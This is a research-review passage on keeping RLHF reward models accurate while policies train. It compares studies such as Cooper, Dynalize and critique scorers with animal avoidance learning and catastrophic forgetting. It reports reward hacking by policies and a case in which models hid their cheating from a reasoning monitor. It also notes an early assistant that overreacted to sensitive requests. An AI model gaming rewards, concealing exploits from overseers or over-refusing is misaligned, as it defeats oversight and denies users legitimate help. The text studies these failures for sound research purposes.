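Continued labelling also keeps the reward model close to the labeller's preferences, which may differ from what the game rewards. In Pong and Breakout, the human labeller cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit at the restart.

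### Reward models that suit only one agent

Unlike the updated reward models in the Atari experiment, the frozen ones received no more corrections and had to train a new agent from scratch. The labels from the original run covered the mistakes that the original agent made. A new agent makes different mistakes, and the reward model may have no labels for them, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the damage came from freezing and how much from changing the agent. A cleaner test would freeze the reward model partway through a run and let the same agent continue. Li and colleagues came closer to that design by freezing their maths critic after the policy had started training, and with yes-or-no rewards the critic held up for 310 steps.

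In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found that some reward models that had worked well for the policy they trained alongside failed to train a new one from scratch. The experiments used small tabular environments and continuous control tasks. How badly the reward models failed depended on their design and on the mix of behaviour in their training data. McKinney and colleagues argue that researchers usually miss such failures because they test only the original policy, and that researchers should also use the reward model to train a new one.

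A reward model corrected online needs to be accurate only about what its own policy does now and might do next. This is a problem for developers who download reward models that others have trained, or who restart the policy in each round as Wolf and colleagues recommend. Brains don't have this problem because their learned evaluators are never moved into another brain.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method for correcting a faulty reward function with feedback. In simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, new policies trained on the repaired reward functions performed near-optimally. But in glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for many more steps than the researchers had used during the repair. They suggest training a new policy for about as long as the repair took. The repair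 seems to hold only up to roughly the amount of optimisation it was exposed to.

### Stored scores that go out of date

Many reinforcement learning algorithms save compute by storing past experience and learning from it repeatedly. If the reward model changes, the stored rewards can become outdated. Suppose a robot drags one leg and the first reward model scores the movement at 0.8. Labellers object, and the updated model scores it at 0.3. If the stored score stays at 0.8, the robot keeps learning from the old score.

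*PEBBLE* (2021), a method for training agents with a human teacher, rescores the stored experience to deal with this. The agent first explores without feedback, so that the teacher has varied behaviour to compare. The method then alternates between fitting the reward model to the teacher's preferences and training the agent on the rescored experience. Ibarz and colleagues had earlier avoided the problem by storing what the agent saw and did but not the reward, which the current reward model computed each time a stored step came up for training.

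Relabelling corrects the data, but a critic trained on the old scores still needs further training. If an update adds 2 points to every score, a PPO critic will underestimate every answer by 2 points until it adjusts to the new scores. GRPO avoids this particular problem because it has no critic. The extra 2 points cancel out as long as the same version of the reward model scores the whole group of answers. The three recent language-model studies below all use GRPO or a close variant.

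### A maths grader that trains with its policy

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on maths problems with known answers. The program Math-Verify can extract a model's final answer and compare it with the known one, but it often fails to recognise answers in unusual formats. On a test set, 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of all correct solutions. More than a quarter of its rejections were mistakes. A learned reward model handles varied formats better, but a policy can learn to exploit it.

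Cooper uses the reward model to score the policy's solutions and a program, Math-Verify, to correct the reward model. In each training step, the policy writes 16 solutions to each problem, and the reward model scores them given the known answer. The system then picks a solution that Math-Verify accepted and has another language model rewrite it to end in a wrong answer. If Math-Verify rejects the rewritten version, the reward model is trained to score the original higher than the rewrite. Cooper relies on Math-Verify's acceptances, which are nearly always right, and uses its rejections only for solutions that were rewritten to be wrong.

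Hong and colleagues compared this with keeping the same reward model static. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the accuracy of the policy trained with the static model rose to 58% and then fell below 52% at around step 120. Its average training reward jumped to nearly 1.0 at the same time, so the static model was giving almost every answer a high reward. In the final results, this policy solved only 29.7% of the problems, compared with 54.6% before training. The co-trained reward model kept giving average rewards of around 0.5, and its policy reached 58.05%. The contrast was the same with a second language model.

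Cooper's benefit came mostly from avoiding the collapse. A policy trained only on Math-Verify's verdicts averaged 57.5% accuracy across five maths tests, against 58.0% for Cooper, so adding a co-trained reward model to a reliable checker gained only about half a percentage point.

It is unclear why the updates worked. The wrong answers in the training pairs were altered versions of the policy's correct solutions, not the policy's own failures, so the reward model may never have been trained on the exploit that ruined the static run. The frequent updates may have made its scores depend more on the final answer, or they may have changed the scores too often for any exploit to work for long. The study does not distinguish between these explanations. It also tested yes-or-no rewards only with the co-trained model, although Li and colleagues' results suggest that such rewards might have helped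 the static one too.

### A scorer for written critiques

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, applied online updating to a task that is harder to check. Their policy was an evaluator that read two answers to a question, wrote a critique and chose the answer it judged better. Rewarding only the choice worked badly because the policy could guess the right one of two answers. Even strong models gave a flawed critique in roughly 20–30% of the cases where they chose correctly.

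The researchers therefore added a reward for critiques that made the same main points as a human's. Human critiques are expensive, so in the main comparison only half of the examples had them. For the other half, a learned scorer predicted how well a critique would have matched a human's. At every training step, the system updated this scorer on the policy's latest critiques of the examples that had human critiques, then used it to score the policy's critiques of the rest.

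A frozen version of the scorer started with similar accuracy but became less accurate as the policy's critiques changed, while the updated one stayed accurate. The effect on the finished policy was small. These are the average accuracies across seven tests of choosing the better answer:

| Reward for critiques that lack a human counterpart | 7-billion-parameter policy | 8-billion-parameter policy |
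|---|---|---|
| None; only the choice counts | 53.5% | 61.7% |
| Frozen scorer | 54.9% | 62.7% |
| Scorer updated at every step | 55.5% | 63.6% |
| Scorer updated faster | 54.1% | Not tested |

Using a scorer brought more than half of the gain, and updating it added less than one percentage point, some of which could be due to chance. The faster version, with twice the learning rate and two passes over the data in each round, did worse than the frozen scorer. The delta rule has the same trade-off between speed and noise. With scoring spread across parallel processes, the whole method lengthened each training step by 26% for the 7-billion-parameter policy and 17% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

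Online updating did not stop every exploit. In longer runs, the policy learned to repeat the same critique. The critiques grew very long and earned more reward, while the choices got worse. Wang and colleagues fixed this by instructing the language model that compared these critiques with human ones to check for repetition first. That language model supplied the ground truth for updating the scorer, so the scorer could be no better than that model's judgments.

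### Penalties written during training

For counselling or creative writing, no program can check an answer, and few prompts have a suitable human comment. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, present Dynalize, a method that keeps the reward model frozen and corrects its scores from outside the model.

Every five training steps, a large language model receives 32 of the policy's recent answers, with those that scored above the average for their prompt marked because training will reinforce them. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to reward and writes a description of one as a new penalty. A smaller language model then checks every answer against the current list of penalties, and each match subtracts 0.5 from the reward. This is a moderate deduction, since under the Bradley-Terry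 formula a gap of 0.5 corresponds to a 62% chance that people would prefer the higher-scored answer. When none of the sampled answers shows a habit any longer, the system drops its penalty.

The habits were often harmless in a single answer. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end of training almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Some habits also spread to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model did not score. Baldo and colleagues measured true quality with an outside benchmark for each task:

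| Benchmark | Reward | Best score | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Frozen reward model | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | Frozen reward model with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing | Frozen reward model | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing | Frozen reward model with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the best score and reduced the later decline but did not remove it. In counselling, much of the gain came from the part of the benchmark that rates whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and templates. The method is best at detecting this kind of fault. Averaged over the last quarter of training, the score on this part was 3.66 with penalties and 2.52 without, while the score for clinical accuracy and competence was 3.73 with penalties and 3.54 without.

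The researchers then tried to fix the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new comparisons from the counselling run, each pairing an answer that matched no penalty with one that matched at least one. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original comparisons, retrained the reward model and trained a new policy against it. Quality rose and then fell as before, while the reward kept climbing. Dynalize wrote mostly different penalties in this run than in the first, so the new policy had mostly found other things to exploit.

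### Why retraining helped in some studies and not in others

| Evaluator | Source of corrections | Timing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari reward models (Ibarz and colleagues) | Game score or human choices, on the agent's latest play | After each of 500 iterations | Exploits appeared but did not last |
| Maths grader (Hong and colleagues) | A checking program with known answers | Every step | No collapse |
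| Critique scorer (Wang and colleagues) | Human critiques | Every step | Accuracy held, with small gains for the policy |
| Penalties on a frozen reward model (Baldo and colleagues) | A language model that reads recent answers | Every five steps | Smaller decline in quality |
| Retrained reward model (Baldo and colleagues) | Comparisons built from those penalties | Once, before a new run | Quality rose, then fell |

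The experiment in the last row differs from the others mainly in its timing. The retrained reward model was frozen again as soon as the new policy began training, so the experiment tests a single repair, not continuous correction. Its result agrees with that of the Atari experiment, where a reward model corrected throughout one run still failed in the next when the corrections stopped.

The new comparisons also added little independent information. To ensure quality, the researchers required each preferred answer to score in the top quarter under the old reward model. The new data therefore taught the reward model to stop rewarding the habits on the list and otherwise to agree with the old one, even where the old one was wrong. New human judgements might have corrected errors that weren't on the list, as they did for Anthropic and Meta between rounds. The experiment shows that a list of known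 exploits is a poor guide to the next one, but not that reward models can't be repaired.

The task matters too. A known answer to a mathematics problem is enough to check whether a solution is right, however the policy has written it, but in counselling each penalty covers only one habit, and a reply can be bad in many ways.

Accuracy on a fixed test set shows little of this, because the policy moves away from the kinds of answer in the test. The co-trained maths grader stayed within half a point of 89.7% on its test throughout training. The counselling reward model scored 78.5% before its repair and 78.6% after.

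### What can go wrong when both models learn

When the evaluator and the policy train together, each one's errors affect the other's training. If the evaluator changes too fast, the policy has to keep adjusting to new scoring, as the results with the faster critique scorer suggest. If it changes too slowly, the policy has time to specialise in exploiting one of its errors. None of these studies gives a rule for finding the right speed on a new task.

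Another risk is that the policy and the reward model come to agree with each other instead of with the truth. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt closely to each other without outside evidence can settle on a shared shortcut. The rewards then look stable, and the models' agreement gives no sign that anything is wrong. The survey cites a system in which one model both wrote and judged the answers. Without human preference data, that model often failed to become a reliable judge.

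A correction can also teach the policy to hide an exploit. The survey describes experiments by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which a language model monitored the written reasoning of other models as they worked on coding tasks. This monitor was better at catching cheating than one that saw only the models' actions. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, some models kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in their reasoning, which made the cheating harder to detect and correct. Baldo and colleagues' method has a similar limitation, since it can penalise only habits that a language model notices in the policy's text.

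An AI judge often has only the policy's own text to go on, so training the policy can change the judge's evidence as well as the policy's behaviour. Thirst is partly protected against this because the gut measures salt separately, so the mouth's estimate of a drink can't alter the evidence that later corrects it. For an AI judge, known answers and human critiques are safer sources of correction because they come from outside the policy. Even so, the policy that repeated its critiques exploited a weakness in the step that compared them with the human ones.

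## When corrections are rare: which cases get labelled

Errors shrink more slowly when corrections are rare. With a learning rate of 0.2, each correction removes a fifth of the error, so the error halves in about three encounters if ground truth follows every one. If ground truth follows one encounter in twenty, at random, the average error shrinks by 1% per encounter (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99) and takes about 69 encounters to halve. If it follows one in a hundred, halving takes about 346 encounters.

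These figures treat every case separately. A neural network spreads each correction to similar cases, so a reward model needs far fewer labels than they suggest, provided that some labelled case resembles the one it has wrong. The figures also assume that corrections are random. An animal gets ground truth only about the actions it takes, which depend on its predictions, so it may correct some errors quickly and others never.

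### Dogs that kept jumping

In 1953 Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne trained dogs to jump a barrier when a signal warned of a strong electric shock. *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) reports that the dogs kept jumping long after the researchers had permanently switched off the shock. *The Effects of Early Experience on the Emotional Responses to Pain* (Melzack, 1954) reports that the jumping continued unchanged for all 200 test trials.

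The delta rule explains why a safe jump taught the dogs nothing. A trained dog expects no shock after jumping, and none comes, so the error is zero. The outdated prediction is about staying put, and a dog that always jumps gets no ground truth about that.

But missing evidence can't be the whole explanation. Most of the dogs kept jumping long after they had stopped showing bodily signs of fear. This was hard to explain under the leading theory of the time, which held that fear drives avoidance and relief from fear rewards it. The dogs seem to have learned that the signal was harmless but kept jumping out of habit.

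Rodents can learn to avoid a danger that has already gone. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes animals that received a shock about ten seconds after a light came on, with no way to escape. Researchers then let them jump to safety and switched off the shocks at the same time. Over the next 20 trials the animals jumped sooner and sooner. The habit lasted for many more trials but decayed, and after 270 trials they were waiting past the time when the shock used to come.

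If avoidance lasts because it keeps people from finding out that the danger has passed, it should fade faster in people whose avoidance never worked well. *Overcoming Avoidance in Anxiety Disorders* (Dymond, 2019) cites an experiment by Xia and colleagues that fits this prediction. When the shocks stopped, people whose response had always prevented them took longest to give it up, those whose response had sometimes worked gave it up sooner, and those whose response had never worked gave it up soonest. People who keep getting shocks despite responding can notice when the shocks end.

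Therapists use the same logic when they block avoidance. A patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder might touch a door handle without washing afterwards, and so find out what happens. Dymond reports that this reliably reduces avoidance in people and animals, though the avoidance can return when it becomes possible again. The effort that avoidance takes also matters. In *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, a lamp's colour warned of a shock that people could prevent by clicking a button, which the experimenters chose because it takes almost no effort. An animal that has to leap a barrier or leave its food has more reason to try staying put.

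The patient does not have to stay in the situation until the fear subsides, either. Krypotos and colleagues cite studies in which patients improved about equally whether their fear was high or low at the end of a session. This is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's reading of the ladder story, in which nothing changed until an override ended the boy's fear.

Two findings in rats limit the argument. *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning Increase Vulnerability* reports that Wistar-Kyoto rats, an anxiety-prone strain, avoided less by the end of a session without shocks but avoided again on the first trial of the next session, so the evidence they had received did not have a lasting effect. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* found that rats that had been able to avoid a shock by standing on a platform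 were not impaired in later learning that the danger had gone. But those rats trained for only two days and still spent more than a quarter of each late warning signal off the platform, so their avoidance never cut them off from the evidence as completely as the dogs' did.

Punishing the avoidance doesn't supply the missing evidence either. *Punishment* (Solomon, 1964) reviews experiments in which researchers shocked animals for a response the animals had learned in order to avoid shock. At first the response usually got stronger. One reading is that the new shock confirmed the old belief that the place was dangerous, so the correction reinforced the error it was meant to remove. An experiment by Carlsmith supports this, because rats stopped running sooner when the punishment differed from the original danger. Rats that had learned to run from a shock stopped sooner when punished with a loud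 horn, and the reverse held for rats that had learned to run from the horn.

### The hot-stove effect

Mark Twain remarked that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will not sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001) named the hot-stove effect after this cat in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. They suggested that an apparent dislike of risk or change, in people and organisations, may come from how learning limits the information they get afterwards.

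Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal (worth 1) half the time and a bad one (worth 0) the other half, so its true value is 0.5. A hundred diners try it once, and each returns only if the average of their meals there is at least 0.5. Fifty have a bad first meal and never return, so their estimate stays at 0. The other fifty go back, and 25 of them end up with an average of 1 and 25 with an average of 0.5. The average estimate across all hundred is then 0.375, which is too low even though everyone remembers their meals correctly. If everyone had gone back, 25 of the disappointed diners would have had a good second meal, and the average would have been 0.5.

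An option with variable results produces more bad first impressions than a steady one with the same average value. Learners who drop an option after a bad first impression will therefore drop risky options more often, even if they don't dislike risk.

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias remains even when learners sample a disliked option less often instead of abandoning it. In the restaurant example, suppose that diners with a good first meal eat there twice more and those with a bad first meal eat there once more. The first group's average estimate is 0.67 and the second's is 0.25, for an overall average of 0.46. This is closer to the true value of 0.5 than if the second group never returned, but still too low, because a bad first meal is averaged with fewer later meals than a good one. Denrell also shows that most learners who update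 their beliefs by Bayes' rule underestimate an option's expected value, so crude averaging is not the only cause of the bias.

The first impression need not come from experience. Krypotos and colleagues describe an experiment in which Augustson and Dougher taught people to sort eight arbitrary symbols into two groups, then paired one symbol with electric shocks. People later pressed a button to avoid shocks when they saw other symbols from the same group, even though no shock had ever followed those symbols. A person who always presses the button can't find out that those symbols are harmless.

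Overestimates, by contrast, tend to be corrected because animals test them by acting on them. A diner who thinks too highly of a restaurant goes there, eats badly and revises the estimate. The errors that remain therefore tend to be underestimates. This bias can be useful when the error concerns a predator, since an animal loses more by testing one real danger than by avoiding several imaginary ones.

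### Whether a value must be experienced again

Two lines of experiment test whether an animal has to meet an outcome again before its value changes, and they point in different directions.

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine studied what they called *incentive learning*. In one of their experiments from the early 1990s, rats pressed a lever for a new food and then received an injection that made them ill. In a later test where the lever delivered nothing, rats that had not tasted the food since the illness pressed about as much as rats whose food had not been linked to illness. Only those that had tasted it again pressed less. Similarly, rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing when full, unless they had already eaten that food when full.

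A stored estimate of the food's value thus guided the rat's lever pressing. A change in the rat's body did not update this estimate until the rat had tasted the food in its new bodily state. The test delivered no food. If it had, each press would have supplied the missing correction.

Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) found that the value rats gave a lever could change without any new taste of what it predicted. Whenever one lever appeared, the rats received a squirt of water in the mouth, several times saltier than the sea. They learned to turn away from that lever and approach another that came with sugar water. Robinson and Berridge then gave them drugs that put their bodies into a state of severe salt shortage, which they had never experienced. When the salt lever next appeared, with no salt delivered, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it about as eagerly as the sugar lever.

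Under a plain delta rule, the salt lever should have kept its negative value until the rats had tasted salt in their new condition. One explanation that fits both results is that the lever reminded the rats of the taste of salt itself, not just that it was bad. If a learned predictor signals that salt is coming, innate circuitry that monitors the body's salt can determine how good or bad that currently is. This fits naturally with Byrnes's model, which has separate predictors for many such quantities. Pressing a lever for food would instead depend on a stored value for the food, which changes only when the animal tastes it again.

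This explanation is uncertain because the experiments differ in other ways. Robinson and Berridge measured attraction to a cue, whereas Dickinson and Balleine measured how much animals worked to obtain a food. Salt appetite is also an unusual drive, because animals innately recognise the taste that will satisfy it.

An ordinary reward model is more like a stored verdict. It combines accuracy, length, tone and other qualities into one score, so if its developers decide they care less about length, they need new comparisons. A model that predicted each quality separately would let them lower the weight on length immediately. Its prediction of any one quality could still be wrong, and only labels would correct it.

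### Four ways to spend a small label budget

When an animal chooses an action, it also determines which of its predictions gets tested. AI developers can make these choices separately, because labellers don't have to judge the same kind of answers that the policy writes. Developers have four main ways to choose what the labellers see.

| Method | What labellers judge | Effect on overrated answers | Effect on underrated answers |
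|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | A random sample of the policy's output | Finds them as often as they occur | Finds them as often as they occur |
| Disagreement | Pairs that several reward models judge differently | Finds them if the models differ | Finds them if the models differ and the policy still writes them |
| Highest scores | The answers the reward model likes best | Finds them quickly | Almost never finds them |
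| Paying to observe | Cases where a label is worth more than it costs | Finds those that would change a decision | Finds those that would change a decision |

Suppose a policy has generated 1,000 answers, ten of which use a trick that the reward model overrates, and the budget covers 50 labels. A random sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten. If the trick lifts all ten into the top 50 scores, labelling the 50 highest-scored answers finds every one. The same method would miss ten excellent answers that the reward model had placed near the bottom. Anthropic's crowdworkers did something similar to labelling the top-scored answers when they compared answers that a reward model had already picked as the best of several.

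Sampling by disagreement needs an ensemble of reward models. Christiano and colleagues used three in their Atari and robot experiments, each trained on its own random sample of the comparisons collected so far. For every pair of clips they showed to a judge, the system drew ten candidate pairs, and it selected the pairs on which the three models' predictions varied most. If all three models give a clip a 50% chance of winning, the variance is zero and the pair may be a close call. If they predict 10%, 50% and 90%, the variance is about 0.11, and a label will show that at least one model is badly wrong.

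Christiano and colleagues found that choosing clips by ensemble disagreement made performance worse than random choice on some tasks. They called the method a crude approximation. Ibarz and colleagues went back to random choice for their Atari work, partly because the ensemble slowed updates to the reward model. Neither team established why disagreement did not help. The models may disagree most about odd clips that have little bearing on how the agent should play. They may also agree about their worst mistakes because they all learned from overlapping data.

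Choosing cases by disagreement may work better with a better measure of uncertainty. In 2024 Vikranth Dwaracherla and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that choosing queries in a similar way let language models reach high performance with far fewer queries than passive sampling. They used a network designed to represent its own uncertainty, and their results depended heavily on both that network and the rule for choosing queries. A simulated judge gave the feedback, so the reduction in queries could be different with real people.

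Christiano and colleagues would have preferred to estimate how much each label is worth. David Krueger, Jan Leike and colleagues had studied this in 2016 under the name *active reinforcement learning*. Their agent receives its reward but sees it only if it accepts a deduction from its total.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. Option A is known to pay 0.5 each time. Option B always pays the same unknown amount, which is 0.8 with probability 0.3 or 0.2 with probability 0.7. B's expected payment is 0.38, so an agent that never pays to see B's result will always choose A. Trying B once lowers the expected payment on that choice by 0.12, and the agent must also pay a fee to see the result. It then knows which option is better, so its expected payment on each later choice is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59, a gain of 0.09. With one choice left after the test, the test loses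 money even if the fee is zero. With 99 left, the test is worth any fee below about 8.8. An agent that calculates this way avoids the hot-stove effect where it matters, because it will test an option that looks bad if the option might be good and enough choices remain.

The example is easy because B has only two possible values and a single look shows which is right. Krueger and colleagues wrote that the calculation is intractable even for simple choices between a few options, so they relied on rules of thumb. With a language model, developers would also have to estimate how labelling one answer would change the scores of millions of others.

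### What more labels buy

The 2017 experiments cost so little that saving labels hardly mattered. Christiano and colleagues put the computing cost of an Atari run at about $25 and the cost of 5,000 labels, at the US minimum wage, at about $36. They also found that people needed a while to understand what was happening in even a very short clip, but that beyond a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to clip length. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per label but less per frame. The researchers therefore chose the shortest clips that did not waste people's time on getting oriented.

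For language models, the √log M rule of Aouad and colleagues assumes that developers choose the M pairs without looking at any results. It does not show how much choosing them more cleverly could add.

The proof guarantees a good result by comparing every pair in a fixed set of answers. With 300,000 comparisons this ranks 774 answers, and the best of them is up to about 3.6 standard deviations above average, by the formula √(2 log N) for N answers. A knockout tournament would use the labels better, because each comparison eliminates one answer. With noise-free labels, 300,000 comparisons would find the best of 300,001 answers, which the formula puts at about 5.0 standard deviations. No scheme can exceed about 5.2 in this model, since 300,000 comparisons involve at most 600,000 answers.

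Choosing pairs by earlier results helps, but it doesn't raise the upper limit. In the model, each answer's quality is independent of the others'. Real reward models, however, generalise, so they can screen a much larger pool and send only the promising answers to labellers. A policy that has already improved also writes better answers for people to compare.

### Which errors survive

Reinforcement learning changes how often each kind of answer turns up for labelling. In an idealised version of training with a KL penalty, which Aouad and colleagues use in their tests, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

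old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β sets how strongly the policy follows the scores. Suppose that before training, the reward model scores 1% of a policy's answers 3 points too high and another 1% 3 points too low, though all the answers are actually equally good. After training with β = 1, the overrated kind makes up 17% of the output and the underrated kind about 0.04%. In a random sample of 1,000 new answers, labellers will see about 170 of the overrated kind and probably none of the underrated kind.

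This is the hot-stove effect again, except that an overestimate is corrected only if someone labels the overrated answer. If the reward model is frozen, its overestimates and underestimates both persist. If developers keep labelling new output, they will tend to remove the overestimates, and the remaining errors should mostly be underestimates.

Underestimates are harder to notice than overestimates. When a policy exploits an overestimate, scores rise while people's opinions of the answers fall, which a team can detect. But if the reward model underrates a good kind of answer, the policy may stop writing it, and the output then contains no examples that would reveal the error. This may have happened with Anthropic's early assistant, which overreacted to anything sensitive. Its reward model had seen few good replies to harmful requests and may have underrated sensible ones.

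To find such errors, labellers have to see answers that the policy would rarely write. The simplest source of these answers is someone else's work. Ibarz and colleagues trained Atari agents that began by imitating an expert. In some runs, they also paired every clip in the first batch with a randomly chosen clip from the expert's recordings and automatically labelled the expert's clip as better. This added two comparisons for each one that the annotator made.

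The expert's demonstrations helped most in games where an agent exploring on its own rarely does anything worth labelling. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents that learned from comparisons alone made no progress, because a judge can't reward a good move that never appears in a clip. Across the experiments, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. But in Enduro, a driving game that the expert played relatively poorly, they made the agents worse.

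## Updating an evaluator without losing what it knew

Fitting a reward model to new human judgements can make it worse at cases it used to score correctly. Suppose a tiny reward model scores an answer by adding two weights, one if the answer sounds confident and one if it cites a source. Both weights are 0.5, so confident answers with a source correctly score 1. Developers then train the model on a batch of confident answers without sources, all labelled 0. The model initially gives these answers 0.5, so training lowers the confidence weight to 0. Confident answers with a source now score only 0.5, although their correct score is still 1.

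Weights of 0 and 1 would score both kinds of answer correctly, and training with the delta rule would reach them if it alternated between the two kinds. The damage happens because both kinds depend on the same weight and the labels arrived in blocks. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning *catastrophic forgetting* in large networks, where nearly every case shares weights with nearly every other.

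### The network that forgot its sums

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the classic demonstration, which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published in 1989. They trained a network on the 17 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9 until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on the 17 corresponding sums for the number 2. Within five learning trials, its accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20%. After 10 trials it was 1%, and by 15 it was zero.

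People also forget, but more gradually. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first pairs faded slowly as they learned the new ones.

A network that fails every old case may still retain something, since some such networks relearn the old material much faster than they first learned it, though others don't. French also cites work in which training networks first on random samples from a highly regular subject eliminated catastrophic forgetting in their later learning. Reward models usually start as language models already trained on a huge range of text, which is some reason to expect them to forget less abruptly than McCloskey and Cohen's network did.

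*Loss of plasticity* is a different problem, in which a network gradually loses the ability to learn anything new. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare et al., 2023) demonstrated it on a sequence of thousands of image-recognition tasks. The paper's remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a few of the network's units to fresh starting values while ordinary training continues. A network can have either problem without the other, and replaying old examples won't help one that can no longer learn.

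Iterated RLHF avoids both problems when developers pool all their labels and fit each new reward model from the original pretrained network. A reward model that keeps training throughout a run, like those in the Atari experiments, lacks both protections unless its developers add them.

### Fast and slow memory in the brain

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that mammals avoid catastrophic forgetting by having two *complementary learning systems*. The hippocampus stores a new experience quickly. The cortex learns slowly, and the hippocampus replays the new experience to it many times, mixed with older ones. The tiny reward model likewise needed its training cases in alternation.

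The hippocampus can store new things quickly because its coding is sparse, meaning that only a small fraction of its neurons is active at a time. If two memories each use a random half of 1,000 neurons, they share about 250, or half of each memory. If each uses 50 neurons, they share two or three, or about 5%, so changing one memory hardly affects the other. French found that sparse coding also greatly reduced forgetting in artificial networks, as long as there weren't too many patterns to learn. But the sparse networks generalised less well, which matters for a reward model because its purpose is to score answers that nobody has labelled.

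There is good evidence that replay happens and helps memory. When an animal rests or sleeps, its hippocampal neurons often repeat the firing sequences from an earlier experience, mostly during brief bursts called sharp-wave ripples. According to *Offline ensemble co-reactivation links memories across days*, disrupting these ripples during sleep impairs later recall, and one study found that prolonging them improved memory.

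The human evidence is mostly correlational. *Electrophysiological mechanisms of human memory consolidation* reports that brain activity specific to items people had studied reappeared more strongly during hippocampal ripples in non-REM sleep, but not when they were awake. *Replay of Learned Neural Firing Sequences during Rest in Human Motor Cortex* describes recordings of replay in people's motor cortex at rest. *Constricted pupil states index neural replay during wakeful rest in humans* (Dash, Claudino and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among 25 people learning a sequence of movements, those with more frequent replay improved more over the rest breaks.

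These studies show that replay helps preserve a recent memory. It is harder to show that replay protects old memories from new learning, as the theory predicts. People can also lose earlier learning this way. In *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (1995), volunteers learned a series of movement tasks, and learning a later task could undo an earlier one, but only under some conditions. The researchers suggested that a skill becomes resistant once the brain has had a chance to consolidate it.

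### Do the brain's evaluators get the same protection?

Most of this evidence concerns places, facts and movements. Much less is known about whether replay also protects what the striatum and the amygdala, a region central to fear learning, have learned about good and bad outcomes. The review *Brain neural patterns and the memory function of sleep* notes that different kinds of memory, including Pavlovian conditioning (learning that a cue predicts a good or bad outcome), rely on different brain networks, each with its own sleep patterns. Findings about the hippocampus therefore may not apply to the striatum and amygdala.

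The closest experiments deal with fear. In *targeted memory reactivation*, researchers present a smell or sound from an earlier learning session while the person or animal sleeps. This usually strengthens memories of routes, movement sequences and facts. *Selective Modulation of Fear Memory in Non-Rapid Eye Movement Sleep* reports conflicting results for fear. In some human studies, presenting a smell from the fear-learning session during deep sleep weakened the fear, but another study found that reactivation strengthened negative memories. Results in rodents also conflict.

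The delta rule suggests a speculative explanation. To retrain a predictor, replay has to supply ground truth as well as the cue. If the sleeping brain replays the smell together with the shock, it confirms the prediction of danger. If it replays the smell alone, the missing shock counts as a negative error and the fear fades. Another possible explanation is timing. *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* describes slow waves of noradrenaline, a chemical linked to alertness, that divide non-REM sleep into distinct phases and seem to influence which memories stabilise and which fade.

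The best animal parallel to McCloskey and Cohen's network involves predicting when a reward will come. French describes rats that learned to press a lever for food that became available 40 seconds into each trial, so their pressing peaked at about that time. The researchers changed the delay to 8 seconds, let the rats adjust, and then changed it back to 40. The rats took as long to relearn the 40-second delay as they had taken to learn the 8-second one. Rats that had first learned both delays in mixed trials could later switch between them quickly. French thinks that training on one delay at a time wiped out the earlier learning, but nobody has shown where in the brain this happened.

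### Replaying old labels

AI developers most often deal with forgetting by mixing old examples with new ones, which they also call replay. For reward models, this means pooling old and new labels. Pooling worked best in the four-round simulation by Wolf and colleagues, though each round took longer to train than the last. Developers also use replay when training policies. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of a chat model. The developers mixed in training data from Llama 3.1, the model they had started from, so that the new versions would still do well on standard benchmarks.

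Replay protects some parts of a system better than others. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) describes agents that learned a series of tasks while replaying old experience. The part that estimates reward kept distinguishing successful steps from unrewarded ones on an early task that the policy always forgot, although the researchers had predicted in writing that this part would forget selectively. In three runs, the difference between the rewards it predicted for the two kinds of steps ended at 99%, 106% and 101% of its original size. Without replay, the new tasks completely overwrote what the network had learned.

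The critic's average estimate for the old tasks also stayed high, rising from 0.84 to 0.91. But a critic is supposed to estimate what the current policy will earn, so a high estimate for a task the policy can no longer do may be an error.

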